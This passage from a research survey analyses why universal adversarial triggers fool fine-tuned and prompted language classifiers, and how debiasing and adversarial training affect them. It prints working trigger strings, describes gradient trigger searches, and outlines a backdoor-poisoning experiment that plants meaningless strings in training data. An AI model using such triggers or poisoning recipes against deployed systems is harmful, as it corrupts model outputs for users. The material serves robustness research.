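Tsymboi and colleagues also found that they generally got better triggers when they searched for ones that disturb one of the model's higher layers. They take this as further evidence that the triggers exploit biases in the datasets. They argue that fine-tuning mainly changes the higher layers, so biases that a model picks up in fine-tuning should accumulate there.

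The premise comes from *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020), which compared BERT-base before and after fine-tuning. For each layer, the paper measured how similar the representations of 5,000 tokens were to one another in both models, then correlated the two sets of similarities. Fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD mostly changed the top layers. Fine-tuning on dependency parsing, which identifies the grammatical relations between words, changed the model from about layer 5 upwards.

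How deep into a model fine-tuning reaches therefore depends on the task. Tsymboi and colleagues compared layers on SST-2, QNLI and MRPC, none of which Merchant and colleagues tested. The models in the two studies also match only in part. ALBERT uses the same weights in every layer, so fine-tuning cannot change the weights of its upper layers without changing those of its lower layers, although the effects of a change can still build up from layer to layer.

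A simpler explanation for the pattern is that higher layers are closer to the output, so disturbing them affects the prediction more directly, while later layers may cancel out a disturbance lower down. This would be true even if every weakness came from pre-training. A useful control would be a model with its pre-trained layers frozen and only the output layer trained. If the higher layers were still the best targets, fine-tuning changes to those layers could not be the reason.

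The triggers published by Tsymboi and colleagues do not support their suggestion that triggers which transfer between tasks should come from lower or middle layers. They reason that such triggers cannot depend on what the model learned for one task. With layers numbered from 0 to 11, the best triggers for transfer between tasks come from layer 7.2 on average, and the best for transfer between models on the same task come from layer 6.2. This difference is the opposite of what their explanation predicts, but it means little because there are only 18 transfers of each kind and the layers vary widely.

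### Sentiment triggers with and without sentiment words

If triggers on film reviews worked only because they contain words like "worthless", the triggers should fail when such words are banned. Three teams found the three-word triggers below by running the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues on the two-class Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The models are Bi-LSTMs or similar networks, and the data differ from GLUE's SST-2 file. Song and colleagues, for example, trained on 6,920 examples, about a tenth as many as SST-2 has.

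| Source | Listed sentiment words | Trigger | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | *on positive reviews* | | |
| Wallace and colleagues | banned | zoning tapping fiennes | 86.2% | 29.1% |
| Song and colleagues | banned | drown soggy timeout | 89.0% | 18.9% |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | allowed | sucks lifeless lifeless | 91.0% | 8.6% |
| | | *on negative reviews* | | |
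| Wallace and colleagues | banned | comedy comedy blutarsky | 86.6% | 23.6% |
| Song and colleagues | banned | vividly riveting soar | 82.6% | 9.1% |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | allowed | vividly thought-provoking captivating | 89.3% | 9.3% |

On positive reviews, accuracy fell by 82 points when the search could use sentiment words and by 57 to 70 points when it could not. The comparison is approximate because the models differ, but most of the effect evidently remains when sentiment words are banned. Part of the remaining effect still comes from sentiment, since the ban did not exclude "soggy" and "riveting".

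The two triggers that Wallace and colleagues found express hardly any opinion, but each contains a name. Fiennes is the surname of two well-known actors, and Blutarsky is a character in the comedy *Animal House*. Singla and colleagues found "compassionately hickenlooper gaghan", which includes the surnames of two film directors and cut accuracy on negative reviews from 80.3% to 8.1%. These names resemble "Spielberg", an accidental cue in SST-2, and are the best sign that triggers for sentiment models exploit more than the meaning of words. But a name may occur only a few times in the training data. Wallace and colleagues report PMI ranks for SNLI and SQuAD but not for the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, so it is unclear how strongly "fiennes" predicts a negative label there.

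The treebank also lacks a proper equivalent of the SNLI experiment with "tv" and "naked". Arockiaraj and colleagues came close by building triggers from the most frequent words in each class, leaving out very common ones. "Bad, much, characters" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 91.0% to 38.1%, but "bad bad bad" was just as effective, so the sentiment word could account for the whole effect. Singla and colleagues tested words from their class impressions on SNLI but not on treebank reviews, because there these words are bound to change the sentiment. An informative version of the experiment would pick words that strongly predict a label but that human judges consider irrelevant to sentiment, and compare them with equally rare words that predict nothing.

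### Transfer between models, datasets and tasks

A trigger that works on several models trained on the same data could be exploiting something in the data or something else the models share, such as similar pre-training. In experiments by Tsymboi and colleagues, three-token triggers from the layerwise search changed 36% to 40% of another model's predictions on QNLI and 24% to 38% on SST-2. Triggers made for the model under attack changed 42% to 51% on QNLI and 45% to 46% on SST-2. The team chose which trigger to transfer by trying candidates on the new model's validation predictions, so an attacker with only one attempt would probably do worse.

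Triggers also transfer between very different networks. The natural-sounding triggers that Song and colleagues found on an LSTM lowered a BERT model's accuracy by 14 points on positive treebank reviews and by 51 on negative ones. Triggers found on BERT lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 41 and 25 points, respectively. BERT's pre-training therefore cannot be the only source of the weakness, since the LSTM did not go through it.

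Song and colleagues also moved triggers between datasets. Triggers found on a treebank model lowered the accuracy of an IMDb model by 29 points on positive reviews and 18 on negative ones, and triggers from the IMDb model worked about as well on the treebank. Different people collected the two datasets in different ways, so quirks of one collection cannot explain this transfer. One possible explanation is the language of film reviewing, including opinion words and the reputations of actors and directors.

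Transfer between tasks is a harder test because the tasks have different labels. Of the QNLI triggers, "trillion unless marylebone", found on ALBERT's QNLI model, worked best on ALBERT's SST-2 model. Tsymboi and colleagues suggest that such triggers exploit flaws from pre-training, which all models built on the same encoder would share. The table shows the fooling rates they report for the layerwise triggers.

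| Found on → used on | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI → SST-2 | 4.7% | 8.9% | 31.7% |
| MRPC → SST-2 | 9.4% | 6.0% | 32.5% |
| SST-2 → QNLI | 21.2% | 15.9% | 36.0% |
| MRPC → QNLI | 17.6% | 25.6% | 21.9% |
| SST-2 → MRPC | 64.8% | 13.9% | 22.8% |
| QNLI → MRPC | 35.5% | 40.9% | 14.0% |

The SST-2 models built on BERT and RoBERTa barely reacted to triggers from other tasks. ALBERT reacted more, but its MRPC trigger was "failing forcing the", and "failing" is a negative word. On MRPC, almost any added words might make the sentences look less like paraphrases. Tsymboi and colleagues did not test random words, so it is unclear how much of each rate comes from a shared flaw.

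### Flaws left over from pre-training

In *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) tested the pre-training explanation more directly. They searched for triggers on a pre-trained RoBERTa-large without using any task data. They took sentences from Wikipedia, hid a word in each, and looked for a short string that made the model least likely to predict the hidden word.

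They then used these triggers against two kinds of classifier built from the same encoder. The conventional kind has a new output layer for the labels, like the fine-tuned encoders in the GLUE experiments. The prompt-based kind keeps the pre-training task, so it adds a phrase such as "It was ___." to a review and fills the gap with "good" or "bad". They trained the prompt-based sentiment classifiers on just 16 treebank examples per label. Each attack used a set of three triggers and succeeded if any of them changed a correct prediction.

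| Classifier for treebank reviews | Five random tokens | Five searched tokens |
|---|---|---|
| prompt-based | 33.0% | 62.6% |
| conventional | 10.8% | 12.0% |

The searched triggers did far better than random ones on the prompt-based classifiers, although the results varied widely with the wording and layout of the prompt. Pre-training can therefore leave a model with weaknesses that an attacker can find before anyone trains it for a task. The conventional classifiers seem to have lost these weaknesses. When the triggers had three tokens instead of five, the searched ones did slightly worse than random ones on the conventional classifiers (6.3% against 7.7%).

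Xu and colleagues attribute the difference to how much fine-tuning changes the model. A conventional classifier bases its answer on the representation of a special token at the start of the text. For these classifiers, the researchers searched for triggers that moved this representation as far as possible, but fine-tuning then shifts it drastically, so the triggers no longer have much effect. A better search might find triggers that still work after fine-tuning. The experiment is still evidence against pre-training as the main source of triggers on SST-2, which has far more training data. Even the prompt-based classifiers became less vulnerable with more training examples.

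Transferred triggers succeeded against BERT and RoBERTa on SST-2 at rates of 5% to 9%, which are no higher than the rates for random triggers against the conventional classifiers. This comparison is rough because the two studies count success differently and use different models.

Xu and colleagues suspect that RoBERTa learned false associations from badly cleaned web text, because many of the triggers they found look like leftover web page text, such as "Videos Loading Replay" and "Email Cancel Send". But the same triggers also changed 46% to 57% of correct predictions in prompt-based sentiment classifiers built on BERT-large. BERT was pre-trained on books and Wikipedia, which should contain little text of this kind, so badly cleaned web text is unlikely to be the whole explanation. *LinkPrompt* (Xu and Wang, 2024) later presented more readable triggers for prompt-based classifiers and reports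 that they also work on Llama 2 and GPT-3.5-turbo.

Pre-training also cannot explain triggers on the older networks. The Bi-LSTM that failed on "zoning tapping fiennes" used ready-made word vectors, but it learned how to combine them from the treebank alone. A general flaw in an encoder would not explain why RTE models resist triggers so much better than QNLI models built on the same encoders.

### Text unlike anything in training

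The trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" does not resemble the opening of a normal film review. Training only determines how a model treats text that resembles its training data, so its answer on other text may be accidental. An attacker can search thousands of words for a sequence that happens to produce the answer they want. A trigger of this kind would not need to contain a label cue.

The clearest evidence that a trigger can work without being a label cue comes from an attack on a character-level model. Wallace and colleagues trained a second sentiment model that builds its word vectors from characters, and searched for a single four-character "word" to put in front of each review. The string "u^{b" lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.1% to 51.5%, and "m&s~" lowered it on negative reviews from 90.1% to 52.2%. Neither string is likely to occur in the treebank, so neither can have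 a meaningful PMI with a label.

If strangeness were enough, though, stranger triggers should do more damage. Besides random word strings, Song and colleagues tried 256 phrases from a text generator and again kept the most damaging one. With three words, the random strings lowered accuracy on negative reviews to 32.8%, and the more fluent phrases lowered it only to 66.8%. On positive reviews, the figures were much closer, at 49.2% and 54.5%. Random strings may also have an advantage unrelated to strangeness, since some of the words in a fluent phrase have to be ones like "the" and "of".

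The other result concerns 256 eight-word candidate triggers for negative reviews, from the gradient search for natural phrases. How unlikely a phrase was under GPT-2 was almost unrelated to its success (correlation −0.08). Being unusually strange therefore does not explain why a phrase like "will deliver a deeply affected children from parents" cut accuracy to 8.6%. All of these phrases were fairly readable, so the result does not cover strings as odd as "m&s~".

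Strangeness alone also doesn't predict which answer a model will give. Attackers need one trigger to make reviews look negative and another to make them look positive, so something in the model, even if accidental, must cause it to treat the two differently. For common words, the cause is a learned association with a label. For four-character strings, it is presumably how the network happens to combine characters, but this explanation gives no further detail.

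Filtering out odd words does not establish why triggers work either. Xu and colleagues deleted every word whose removal made the text more probable according to GPT-2. This reduced the success rate of their five-token triggers on prompt-based sentiment classifiers from 62.6% to 14.4%, and lowered ordinary accuracy by 2.5 points. The result shows that the triggers are easy to detect, but the filter would also remove "nobody" from the start of a hypothesis, where the word works for a different reason.

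### Sensitivity to meaning

Arockiaraj and colleagues report that the trigger "irredeemably disgusting garbage" failed on several positive reviews that begin with criticism and end with praise, such as one that calls a film "hardly a masterpiece" but recommends it. They suspect that their model has learned to give more weight to what follows "but" or "still". If so, it reasonably treats the trigger as the opening complaint of a mixed review. They offer this as a guess based on a handful of examples, and also raise the simpler possibility that some reviews are too positive for three words to outweigh.

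Subhash, Bialas and colleagues (2023), in *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?*, propose that even triggers that look like nonsense have a meaning to the model. They think the search finds a string whose internal representation is close to that of the text the attacker wants. They first confirmed that sentiment triggers work on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Five tokens lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 89.2% to 2.4%, and ten tokens to 0.4%. They also checked whether the model gave the trigger disproportionate attention, but found no conclusive evidence that it did.

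Their evidence for the idea itself comes from GPT-2, which continues a text instead of classifying it. They took triggers that made it write racist, anti-vaccination or flat-Earth text, averaged the last-layer representations of each trigger's tokens, and compared this average with the representations of various groups of sentences. After they compressed the data to between 3 and 250 dimensions, the triggers were closest to the kind of text they had been optimised to produce.

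This only weakly supports a claim about sentiment. The anti-vaccination trigger contains "vaccinated" and "Poison", so we would expect it to lie near sentences about vaccines. It was also close to sentences in favour of vaccination, and the flat-Earth trigger was close to sentences that reject the theory. The representations seem to capture the topic better than the writer's attitude, but only attitude matters in SST-2. Repeating the test on the last layer of a sentiment classifier would prove little, because a trigger that makes the model answer "negative" must end up near negative reviews there. A better test would compare the trigger with negative reviews in the encoder before fine-tuning.

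Even when a trigger's meaning is relevant to the label, models may give it too much weight. Suppose a model treats each word as separate evidence, and 95% of the reviews containing "lifeless" are negative. Each occurrence then adds $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ to the log-odds of a negative label, so two occurrences add 5.9. That is enough to flip the prediction for a review that the model gave a 99% probability of being positive (log-odds of 4.6). A human reader would learn almost nothing from the second "lifeless". Triggers such as "sucks lifeless lifeless" and "useless endurance useless" suggest that real models also treat repeated words as additional evidence.

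How much of the triggers' success on SST-2 is legitimate depends on how people would label the altered reviews. Tsymboi and colleagues did not ask people for the sentiment of these reviews, and Song and colleagues asked crowdworkers to judge only naturalness. Researchers could have annotators label the reviews without knowing about the attack, then count an error only when the model changed its answer and the annotators did not. "Zoning tapping fiennes" would probably still succeed by this measure, while "irredeemably disgusting garbage" might lose much of its effect.

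## Whether adding or removing cues changes the vulnerability

So far, the evidence linking triggers to label cues is mostly correlational, and only experiments that add or remove cues can show whether the link is causal. Adding a cue has a clear effect, because a planted word readily becomes a trigger. The effect of removing natural cues is much less certain, because the teams that cleaned the data did not search for triggers afterwards. Other teams did search for new triggers, but without removing the artefacts from the data.

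### Planting a cue

An attacker who can edit a model's training data can plant a backdoor, a word or phrase that makes the model give an answer the attacker has chosen. He, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Backdoor Poisoning Attacks through the Lens of Spurious Correlation*, treat backdoors as man-made label cues. They inserted meaningless strings such as "cf", "tq" and "mb" into 20% of the training items in SST-2 and QNLI. They labelled all of these items "negative" in SST-2 and "entailment" in QNLI, where "entailment" means that the sentence contains the answer to the question. They then fine-tuned BERT on the altered data.

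On ordinary test items, the models were about as accurate as models trained on clean data. But when test items with the other label contained the strings, the models predicted the planted label every time.

To remove the backdoor, He and colleagues computed the z-statistic of every word and discarded all training items that contained an extreme outlier. They adapted this filter from work on natural cues, including a 2022 paper by Yuxiang Wu and others on inference datasets. After retraining, the strings produced the planted label in only 9.4% of cases on SST-2 and 4.8% on QNLI. Models that had never seen the strings in training did so in 9.0% and 5.4% of cases, so what remained was ordinary error. Common words worked just as well as meaningless strings. When the team planted frequent words, the success rate was over 99% on both datasets before filtering, and 9.2% and 5.2% afterwards. (The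 table with these figures appears to have its headings for accuracy and success rate swapped.)

The training data alone can therefore create a trigger that works on almost any input, and removing the cue destroys that trigger. But natural cues differ from planted ones in two ways:

- **Strength.** A word that occurs in 6,000 items, always with the same one of two equally common labels, has a z-statistic of $\sqrt{6000}\approx 77$. The planted strings were about this strong, whereas a name like "fiennes" may occur only a few times in film reviews. The difference is smaller for SNLI's strongest cues, such as "nobody is".
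- **Correctness of the labels.** Many of the altered items had false labels, which the model could learn only by relying on the planted string or by memorising the items. Items with natural artefacts mostly have correct labels, so a model could also learn them by comparing the two sentences.

He and colleagues also ran their full filter, which uses sentence structure as well as words, on clean data. Accuracy hardly changed, falling from 92.4% to 92.0% on SST-2 and from 91.4% to 91.2% on QNLI. A trigger search on the resulting models could have shown whether removing the strongest natural cues makes a model safer, but they tested only planted triggers.

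In another experiment, on the news dataset AG News, they planted a sentence structure instead of a word. The filter caught about 92% of the altered items, but the rest, about 2% of the training data, were enough to keep the success rate at 99.5%. If triggers still work after researchers have removed most of a natural artefact, the part they missed may be the reason.

*A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) uses planted cues to defend a model. The defender picks words such as "queen gambit", trains the model to associate them strongly with a label, and trains a second classifier to recognise their effect in the model's last layer. An attacker who searches for a universal trigger should then find the planted words, and the second classifier can detect their use. This works only if the search tends to find strong label cues, which the artefact explanation also assumes.

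### Removing cues from the data

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, removed natural cues from SNLI and MNLI. They looked for patterns of up to three words, with gaps allowed, that occur in at least 50 training hypotheses and mostly with one label. In MNLI, for example, 92.4% of the hypotheses that contain "There are no" are contradictions. They discarded every training item with a pattern above a chosen threshold, then balanced the labels. Because a smaller training set lowers accuracy anyway, they also trained models on random subsets of the same size.

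The table shows the results for ESIM on SNLI's test set and MNLI's mismatched development set. In "easy" items, all the patterns in the hypothesis point to the correct label, and in "hard" items they all point to a wrong one.

| Training data | Share kept | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, complete | 100% | 87.6% | 97.6% | 68.2% |
| SNLI, random subset | 43.8% | 85.9% | 97.2% | 64.2% |
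| SNLI, filtered | 43.8% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 68.8% |
| MNLI, complete | 100% | 76.7% | 93.9% | 65.6% |
| MNLI, random subset | 53.1% | 73.9% | 93.8% | 61.6% |
| MNLI, filtered | 53.1% | 73.2% | 84.8% | 66.4% |

Filtering made ESIM less dependent on the cues. Compared with training on the random subsets, it raised accuracy on hard items by nearly five points and lowered it on easy items by nine. But models trained on the filtered data beat those trained on the complete data by less than one point on hard items, because having fewer training items cancelled out most of the gain. ESIM also needed little data to learn the cues. Trained on a random 4% of SNLI, about 22,000 items, it already scored 94.6% on easy items and only 48.9% on hard ones.

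Filtering may not be the best way to make a trigger word ineffective. If the filter discards every training item that contains "nobody", whatever its label, the model gets no evidence that the word is compatible with all three labels. It may still treat "nobody" as a sign of contradiction because it has learned to treat words with similar vectors that way.

Zhang and colleagues kept all the items and gave them different weights. They used BERT to estimate the probability $P(y \mid h)$ of each item's label $y$ from its hypothesis $h$ alone, and weighted the item by $1/P(y \mid h)$. The total weight of each label for a given hypothesis is then

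$$P(y \mid h)\cdot\frac{1}{P(y \mid h)}=1,$$

so the hypothesis no longer favours any label. An item whose label has a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 1.1, and one whose label has a probability of 0.05 gets a weight of 20. Because small errors in the estimate can change the largest weights a great deal, the team used $1/((1-\epsilon)P(y \mid h)+\epsilon)$ instead. With $\epsilon=0.01$, the second weight falls from 20 to about 17.

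With suitable values of $\epsilon$, the weights removed nearly all of the hypothesis-only cues. The AUC of a hypothesis-only network fell from 0.85 to 0.53 on SNLI and from 0.73 to 0.49 on matched MNLI, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. But the accuracy of DIIN, an older network that reads both sentences, fell from 87.0% to 78.9% on SNLI and from 76.2% to 66.7% on MNLI. On the items that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, DIIN gained 1.6 points on SNLI but lost 4.0 on MNLI. Its accuracy on JOCI, where MNLI's cues are misleading, rose from 41.2% to 48.6%.

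A third method is to add more counterexamples. Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *Towards Robustifying NLI Models Against Lexical Dataset Biases*, looked for MNLI hypotheses that contain "not", "no", "any", "never" or "anything" but are not contradictions. Their BiLSTM labelled only 45.7% of such test items correctly. Adding 20,000 repeated counterexamples from the training data raised accuracy to 49.0%, while adding 50,000 raised it only to 47.9%. Repetition adds no new sentences, so the model may have memorised the repeated items.

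None of these three studies searched for triggers against the models trained on the changed data. They show that models can become less dependent on cues, but not whether this makes them harder to attack.

### Discounting cues during training

Other methods leave the data as they are and use a deliberately biased model to guide the main one. The biased model may see only the hypothesis, or be too small to learn much beyond simple cues. In the version called product of experts, training combines the probabilities $p_b$ of the biased model and $p_m$ of the main model:

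$$p_c=\operatorname{softmax}(\log p_b+\log p_m).$$

Suppose the main model still gives each of the three labels a probability of one third, so the combined probabilities equal those of the biased model. For an item containing "nobody", the biased model might give contradiction a probability of 0.9 and entailment 0.05. If the correct label is contradiction, the gradient is proportional to $1-0.9=0.1$, and the main model learns little from the item. If the correct label is entailment, the gradient is proportional to $1-0.05=0.95$. The main model therefore learns mostly from items whose labels the cues don't predict.

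Debiased focal loss has a similar effect. It multiplies the usual penalty by $(1-p_b)^\gamma$, where $p_b$ is the biased model's probability for the correct label. With $\gamma=2$, the two items above get weights of 0.01 and 0.90.

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) tested several debiasing methods on BERT. For models fine-tuned on MNLI, the best methods raised accuracy on the non-entailment examples in HANS from 38.9% to 75.3% for the lexical overlap rule and from 6.5% to 57.6% for the subsequence rule.

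They then examined whether the models still represented the cues internally. For each model, they trained a linear classifier to tell from BERT's representation of a pair whether the premise contains every word of the hypothesis. They measured how many bits per pair it takes to transmit the correct answers using this classifier. Without it, each answer takes one bit, because the two possible answers are equally common. With it, each answer took about 0.31 bits for an ordinary fine-tuned model and 0.21 for the most robust debiased one, so the overlap was easier to extract from the debiased model. Robustness rose with the ease of extracting the cue in six of the seven combinations of cue and dataset they tested. The exception was negation words in MNLI, where the correlation was −0.26 across seven models.

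A model may need to detect a cue to discount it, so the result does not have to mean that debiasing failed. Mendelson and Belinkov say that more accessible bias is not necessarily bad. They did not search for triggers that make the model rely on the cue again, so their study leaves open whether an attacker could find one.

Adversarial training aims to remove the cues from the model's representation of the hypothesis. A second classifier is trained to predict the label from that representation, while the model is trained to make the classifier fail. Liu and colleagues gave extra weight in this training to items with and without their patterns, and applied it to InferSent on SNLI. Accuracy rose from 58.9% to 67.3% on hard items, but fell from 97.2% to 78.2% on easy items and from 84.5% to 80.9% overall. *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial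 Training* (2020) reports that a new classifier can often relearn the bias from the finished representations, and that using several opposing classifiers at once reduces this problem. It also reports that models generalise better to other datasets the more bias this training removes. In Mendelson and Belinkov's experiments, bias was usually easier to extract from the representations of more robust models, but the methods they tested correct a model's predictions and don't act directly on its representations.

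Debiasing can greatly reduce accuracy on the original dataset. *Reliable Evaluations for Natural Language Inference based on a Unified Cross-dataset Benchmark* (2020) compares several debiasing methods for a BiLSTM trained on SNLI. With DRiFt, accuracy on SNLI fell from 79.6% to 71.3%, while accuracy across other datasets rose from 49.4% to 52.7%. With Learned-Mixin, accuracy on SNLI fell to 56.4%, while accuracy across the other datasets rose by only 1.7 points.

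Zhou and Bansal came closest to testing a debiased model against triggers. They trained a second network that ignores word order, and forced the main model's output to be orthogonal to (in effect, uncorrelated with) the second network's. The main model then had to rely more on how the words combine. Its accuracy on the counterexamples with "not" and similar words rose from 45.7% to 56.3%. They also tested the model with fixed phrases at the end of each hypothesis, such as "and false is not true" and others with different negation words. Accuracy on the non-contradictions among these items rose from 38.7% to 48.0%, while accuracy on ordinary MNLI items fell by 1.4 points. Reducing reliance on word cues therefore gave moderate protection against ready-made phrases, though a search for new phrases might have found stronger ones.

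### Training on the triggers themselves

The most direct fix is to add triggers to the training data with the correct labels. Three teams did this, but only two looked for new triggers afterwards. The table shows accuracy under attack, except in the second row, which shows the attack's average success rate.

| Study | Data and model | Before | After | Triggers used after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
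| Verma and Agarwal | SNLI entailments, ELECTRA-small | 25.8% accuracy | 90.1% accuracy | the old ones |
| Lin and colleagues | SNLI and MNLI, BERT | over 79% success | under 5% success | new ones |
| Arockiaraj and colleagues | Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 3.0% accuracy | 48.8% accuracy | new ones |

Verma and Agarwal took 6,000 SNLI training items, put triggers in front of half the hypotheses and trained ELECTRA on all the items for one more pass. Accuracy under attack rose to 87.5% on neutral examples and 92.0% on contradictions. On unaltered items, accuracy changed by less than two points for each label. They take this recovery as a sign that the fault lay in the dataset rather than the model's design.

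This conclusion goes too far, because the recovery shows only that ELECTRA can learn to disregard certain words in front of a hypothesis. It could probably learn to disregard meaningless strings unrelated to SNLI's artefacts just as quickly. Zhou and Bansal's experiments show that such learning can be narrow, since their BiLSTM learned to handle added phrases without becoming any less dependent on the cue. After they trained it on 500 items with added phrases, its accuracy on non-contradictions with such phrases rose from 38.7% to 65.8%, but its accuracy on natural counterexamples with "not" and similar words stayed at 45.7%.

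After retraining, ELECTRA was slightly more accurate with triggers than without them for all three labels. The differences are small enough to be chance, but they could also come from a new label cue. The attack used different words for each label, such as "nobody" for entailments and "cats" for neutral examples. If the retraining items did the same, the model could have learned that "nobody" in first place indicates entailment. Verma and Agarwal describe the triggers as uniformly distributed, but do not specify whether each one appeared with all three labels.

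In *Training NLI Models Through Universal Adversarial Attack*, Lin, Liu and colleagues replace the whole hypothesis with a fixed string of words, to keep models from learning to ignore an added string. The attack succeeds when the model judges that the premise entails the string. This judgement is almost always wrong, since hardly any string follows from every premise. For RoBERTa-large trained on SNLI, "a exceeds lowly herein1974" succeeded with every premise in the validation set. Across six models and both datasets, the strings found by gradient search succeeded with more than 79% of premises on average.

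These strings share almost no words with the premises, so they are also relevant to why short triggers rarely turn contradictions into entailments in SNLI. A model can evidently predict entailment despite low overlap if nothing else in the hypothesis points to another label. Several of the strings contain general words such as "human", "individuals" and "something", similar to those crowdworkers used in entailments.

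The repair, called TUNAS, runs this search 40 times during fine-tuning, pairs the strings it finds with premises, labels the pairs neutral and adds them to the training data. A new search against the finished BERT models produced strings that worked on fewer than 5% of premises on average, and accuracy on ordinary items changed by less than half a point. But an attacker needs only one good string, and the best new string for each model still worked on 27% to 39% of premises. For BERT-base on SNLI, the best was "human person played outside.", which worked on 32%. Since many SNLI captions describe people playing outdoors, some of these predictions may be correct.

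BERT may also have learned to answer "neutral" whenever a hypothesis is ungrammatical. Lin and colleagues tested this with 300 real hypotheses that the models wrongly accepted for many premises. TUNAS reduced the success of these sentences on SNLI by 31% for BERT-base and 21% for BERT-large, so some of the improvement carried over to normal sentences.

All of the original SNLI and MNLI items were still in the training data, so a model can learn from a dataset full of artefacts and still resist this attack if it gets enough examples that contradict the cues. This is compatible with the artefact explanation, because the added items weaken the cues. For example, "human" is a weaker sign of entailment if it also appears in many neutral items. Lin and colleagues did not test triggers such as "nobody" in front of an otherwise unchanged hypothesis. A model that has learned to answer "neutral" more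 readily might even be easier to push from entailment to neutral.

Arockiaraj and colleagues repeatedly searched for triggers that would fool a sentiment model, added them to the training data and retrained the model. In their tables, accuracy under triggers meant to make the model label negative reviews as positive rose from 3.0% to 48.8% after 100 rounds, although their abstract gives the starting point as 12%. Accuracy on unaltered reviews rose from 82.5% to 83.9%. The best version trained only on reviews that began with triggers. When the original reviews were also included, accuracy under attack reached just 32.9%.

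They conclude that the weakness came from the dataset, but new triggers still made the model misclassify about half of the reviews. Either 100 rounds were too few to neutralise all the cues, or something other than cues contributed to the errors. The triggers could also contain sentiment words, which may change a review's correct label, so perfect accuracy may not be the right target.

### The missing experiment

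Wallace and colleagues say that artefacts cause the vulnerability of SNLI models, but no published study appears to have removed natural artefacts from SNLI or the three GLUE datasets and then searched for new universal triggers. The experiment would combine existing methods.

Researchers would start with MNLI, whose artefacts are well known, and fine-tune BERT and RoBERTa on three versions of it. The first is the original dataset. The second uses weights like those of Zhang and colleagues to balance the labels for each hypothesis, but extends them to balance the labels for each level of word overlap too. The third uses random weights with the same spread, since uneven weights alone can make a model less accurate and perhaps more fragile. If a hypothesis-only classifier trained on the second version does better than guessing, too many cues remain, as the AG News result shows that even a small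 remainder can matter.

Fine-tuning runs differ greatly in how much they rely on cues, so each version needs perhaps ten runs. For each pair of original and target labels, the team would then search for triggers against every model separately, with the same number of attempts per model. They would also test the triggers found on the original models, along with random words as common as the trigger words. Human annotators would check a sample of the altered pairs to see whether the correct label had changed.

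Let $D$ be the fall in accuracy due to the best new triggers, minus the fall due to random words. The share of the vulnerability that the artefacts explain is then roughly

$$E=1-\frac{D_{\text{balanced}}}{D_{\text{random weights}}}.$$

$E$ is two thirds if new triggers lower accuracy by 60 points more than random words do in the models with random weights, and by 20 points more in the balanced models. An $E$ close to one would support the strong form of the artefact explanation. If the old triggers fail in the balanced models but new ones work as well as they do in the models with random weights, $E$ is close to zero, which is consistent with only the weak form. The new trigger words would then need examining. They might be cues that the balancing missed, rare words with unusual embeddings, or words whose associations come from pre-training.

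For QNLI, the researchers would first have to identify the artefacts, for example by testing whether a number in the sentence predicts "yes" regardless of the question. SST-2 needs a different design because removing words like "dull" would remove the task along with the cue. The researchers could balance only accidental cues, such as actors' and directors' names, and ban sentiment words from the trigger search. They would also have to keep all fragments of a sentence together when balancing.

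Computing costs are not a serious obstacle. Arockiaraj and colleagues ran 100 rounds of searching and retraining in about two hours, although with a small dataset. The human labels would probably cost the most.

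## Whether prompted language models use the same cues

Fine-tuning on a benchmark lets a model learn the benchmark's label cues. People mostly use large language models without this step, describing the task in a prompt and asking for a one-word answer. If a cue also helps a prompted model on MNLI, the model must have learned it from other data, or its pre-training text must have included MNLI items.

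Researchers have mainly studied this by damaging the input. If a model still answers correctly without the words a reader would need, it must be using something else.

### Removing nouns and verbs

Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021), in *NLI Data Sanity Check*, removed whole classes of words from MNLI. Without nouns, one premise reads "To be sure, not all are" and its hypothesis "Every single is a". BERT, fine-tuned on intact items, correctly labelled this pair a contradiction. BERT's accuracy on matched items fell from 83.7% to 69.8% without nouns and to 74.0% without verbs.

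The team took high accuracy on damaged text as a sign of artefacts. The example shows that this inference can be wrong, because "not all" conflicts with "every single". But BERT also correctly labelled "The of saving" as an entailment of "The, or Where the?", which no reader could work out from the meaning.

Systems differ in how well they do on intact items, so Talman and Chatzikyriakidis measure the share of above-chance performance that a system retains:

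$$R=100\cdot\frac{s_{\text{pert}}-c}{s_{\text{clean}}-c}.$$

Here $s_{\text{clean}}$ and $s_{\text{pert}}$ are the scores on intact and damaged items, and $c$ is the score expected from guessing, which is 33.3% for MNLI. An $R$ of 100 means no loss, and 0 means a fall to chance. For example, the prompted model Qwen3.8-27B scores 88.9% on intact MNLI items, which is 55.6 points above chance. Its $R$ without nouns is 63, so it keeps 63% of those points, or 35, and scores about 68%.

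*How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues, 2022) extended the experiment to most of GLUE with a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. The table shows the model's accuracies, with the resulting $R$ in brackets.

| Task | Intact | No nouns | No verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 94.6% | 87.3% (84) | 89.3% (88) |
| MNLI, matched | 87.9% | 72.9% (72) | 77.6% (81) |
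| QNLI | 92.6% | 71.0% (49) | 87.4% (88) |

The high figures for SST-2 are weak evidence of artefacts, because a review can still express sentiment after its nouns are removed. One negative review becomes "an unclassifiably awful in - and", which is still plainly negative. RoBERTa correctly classified 761 reviews without their nouns, and a standard list of sentiment words gave the right label for 383 of them.

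Nouns matter most in QNLI, presumably because the answer to a question usually contains one. But removing nouns from the training data as well as the test data raised accuracy from 71.0% to 82.0%, so the remaining words still carry plenty of information about the label. Numerals seem to add little to this. Removing them from both training and test data lowered RoBERTa's accuracy by only 0.4 points, which suggests that it doesn't rely much on them as a cue for "yes", although neighbouring words such as "kilometres" may still indicate that a number was there.

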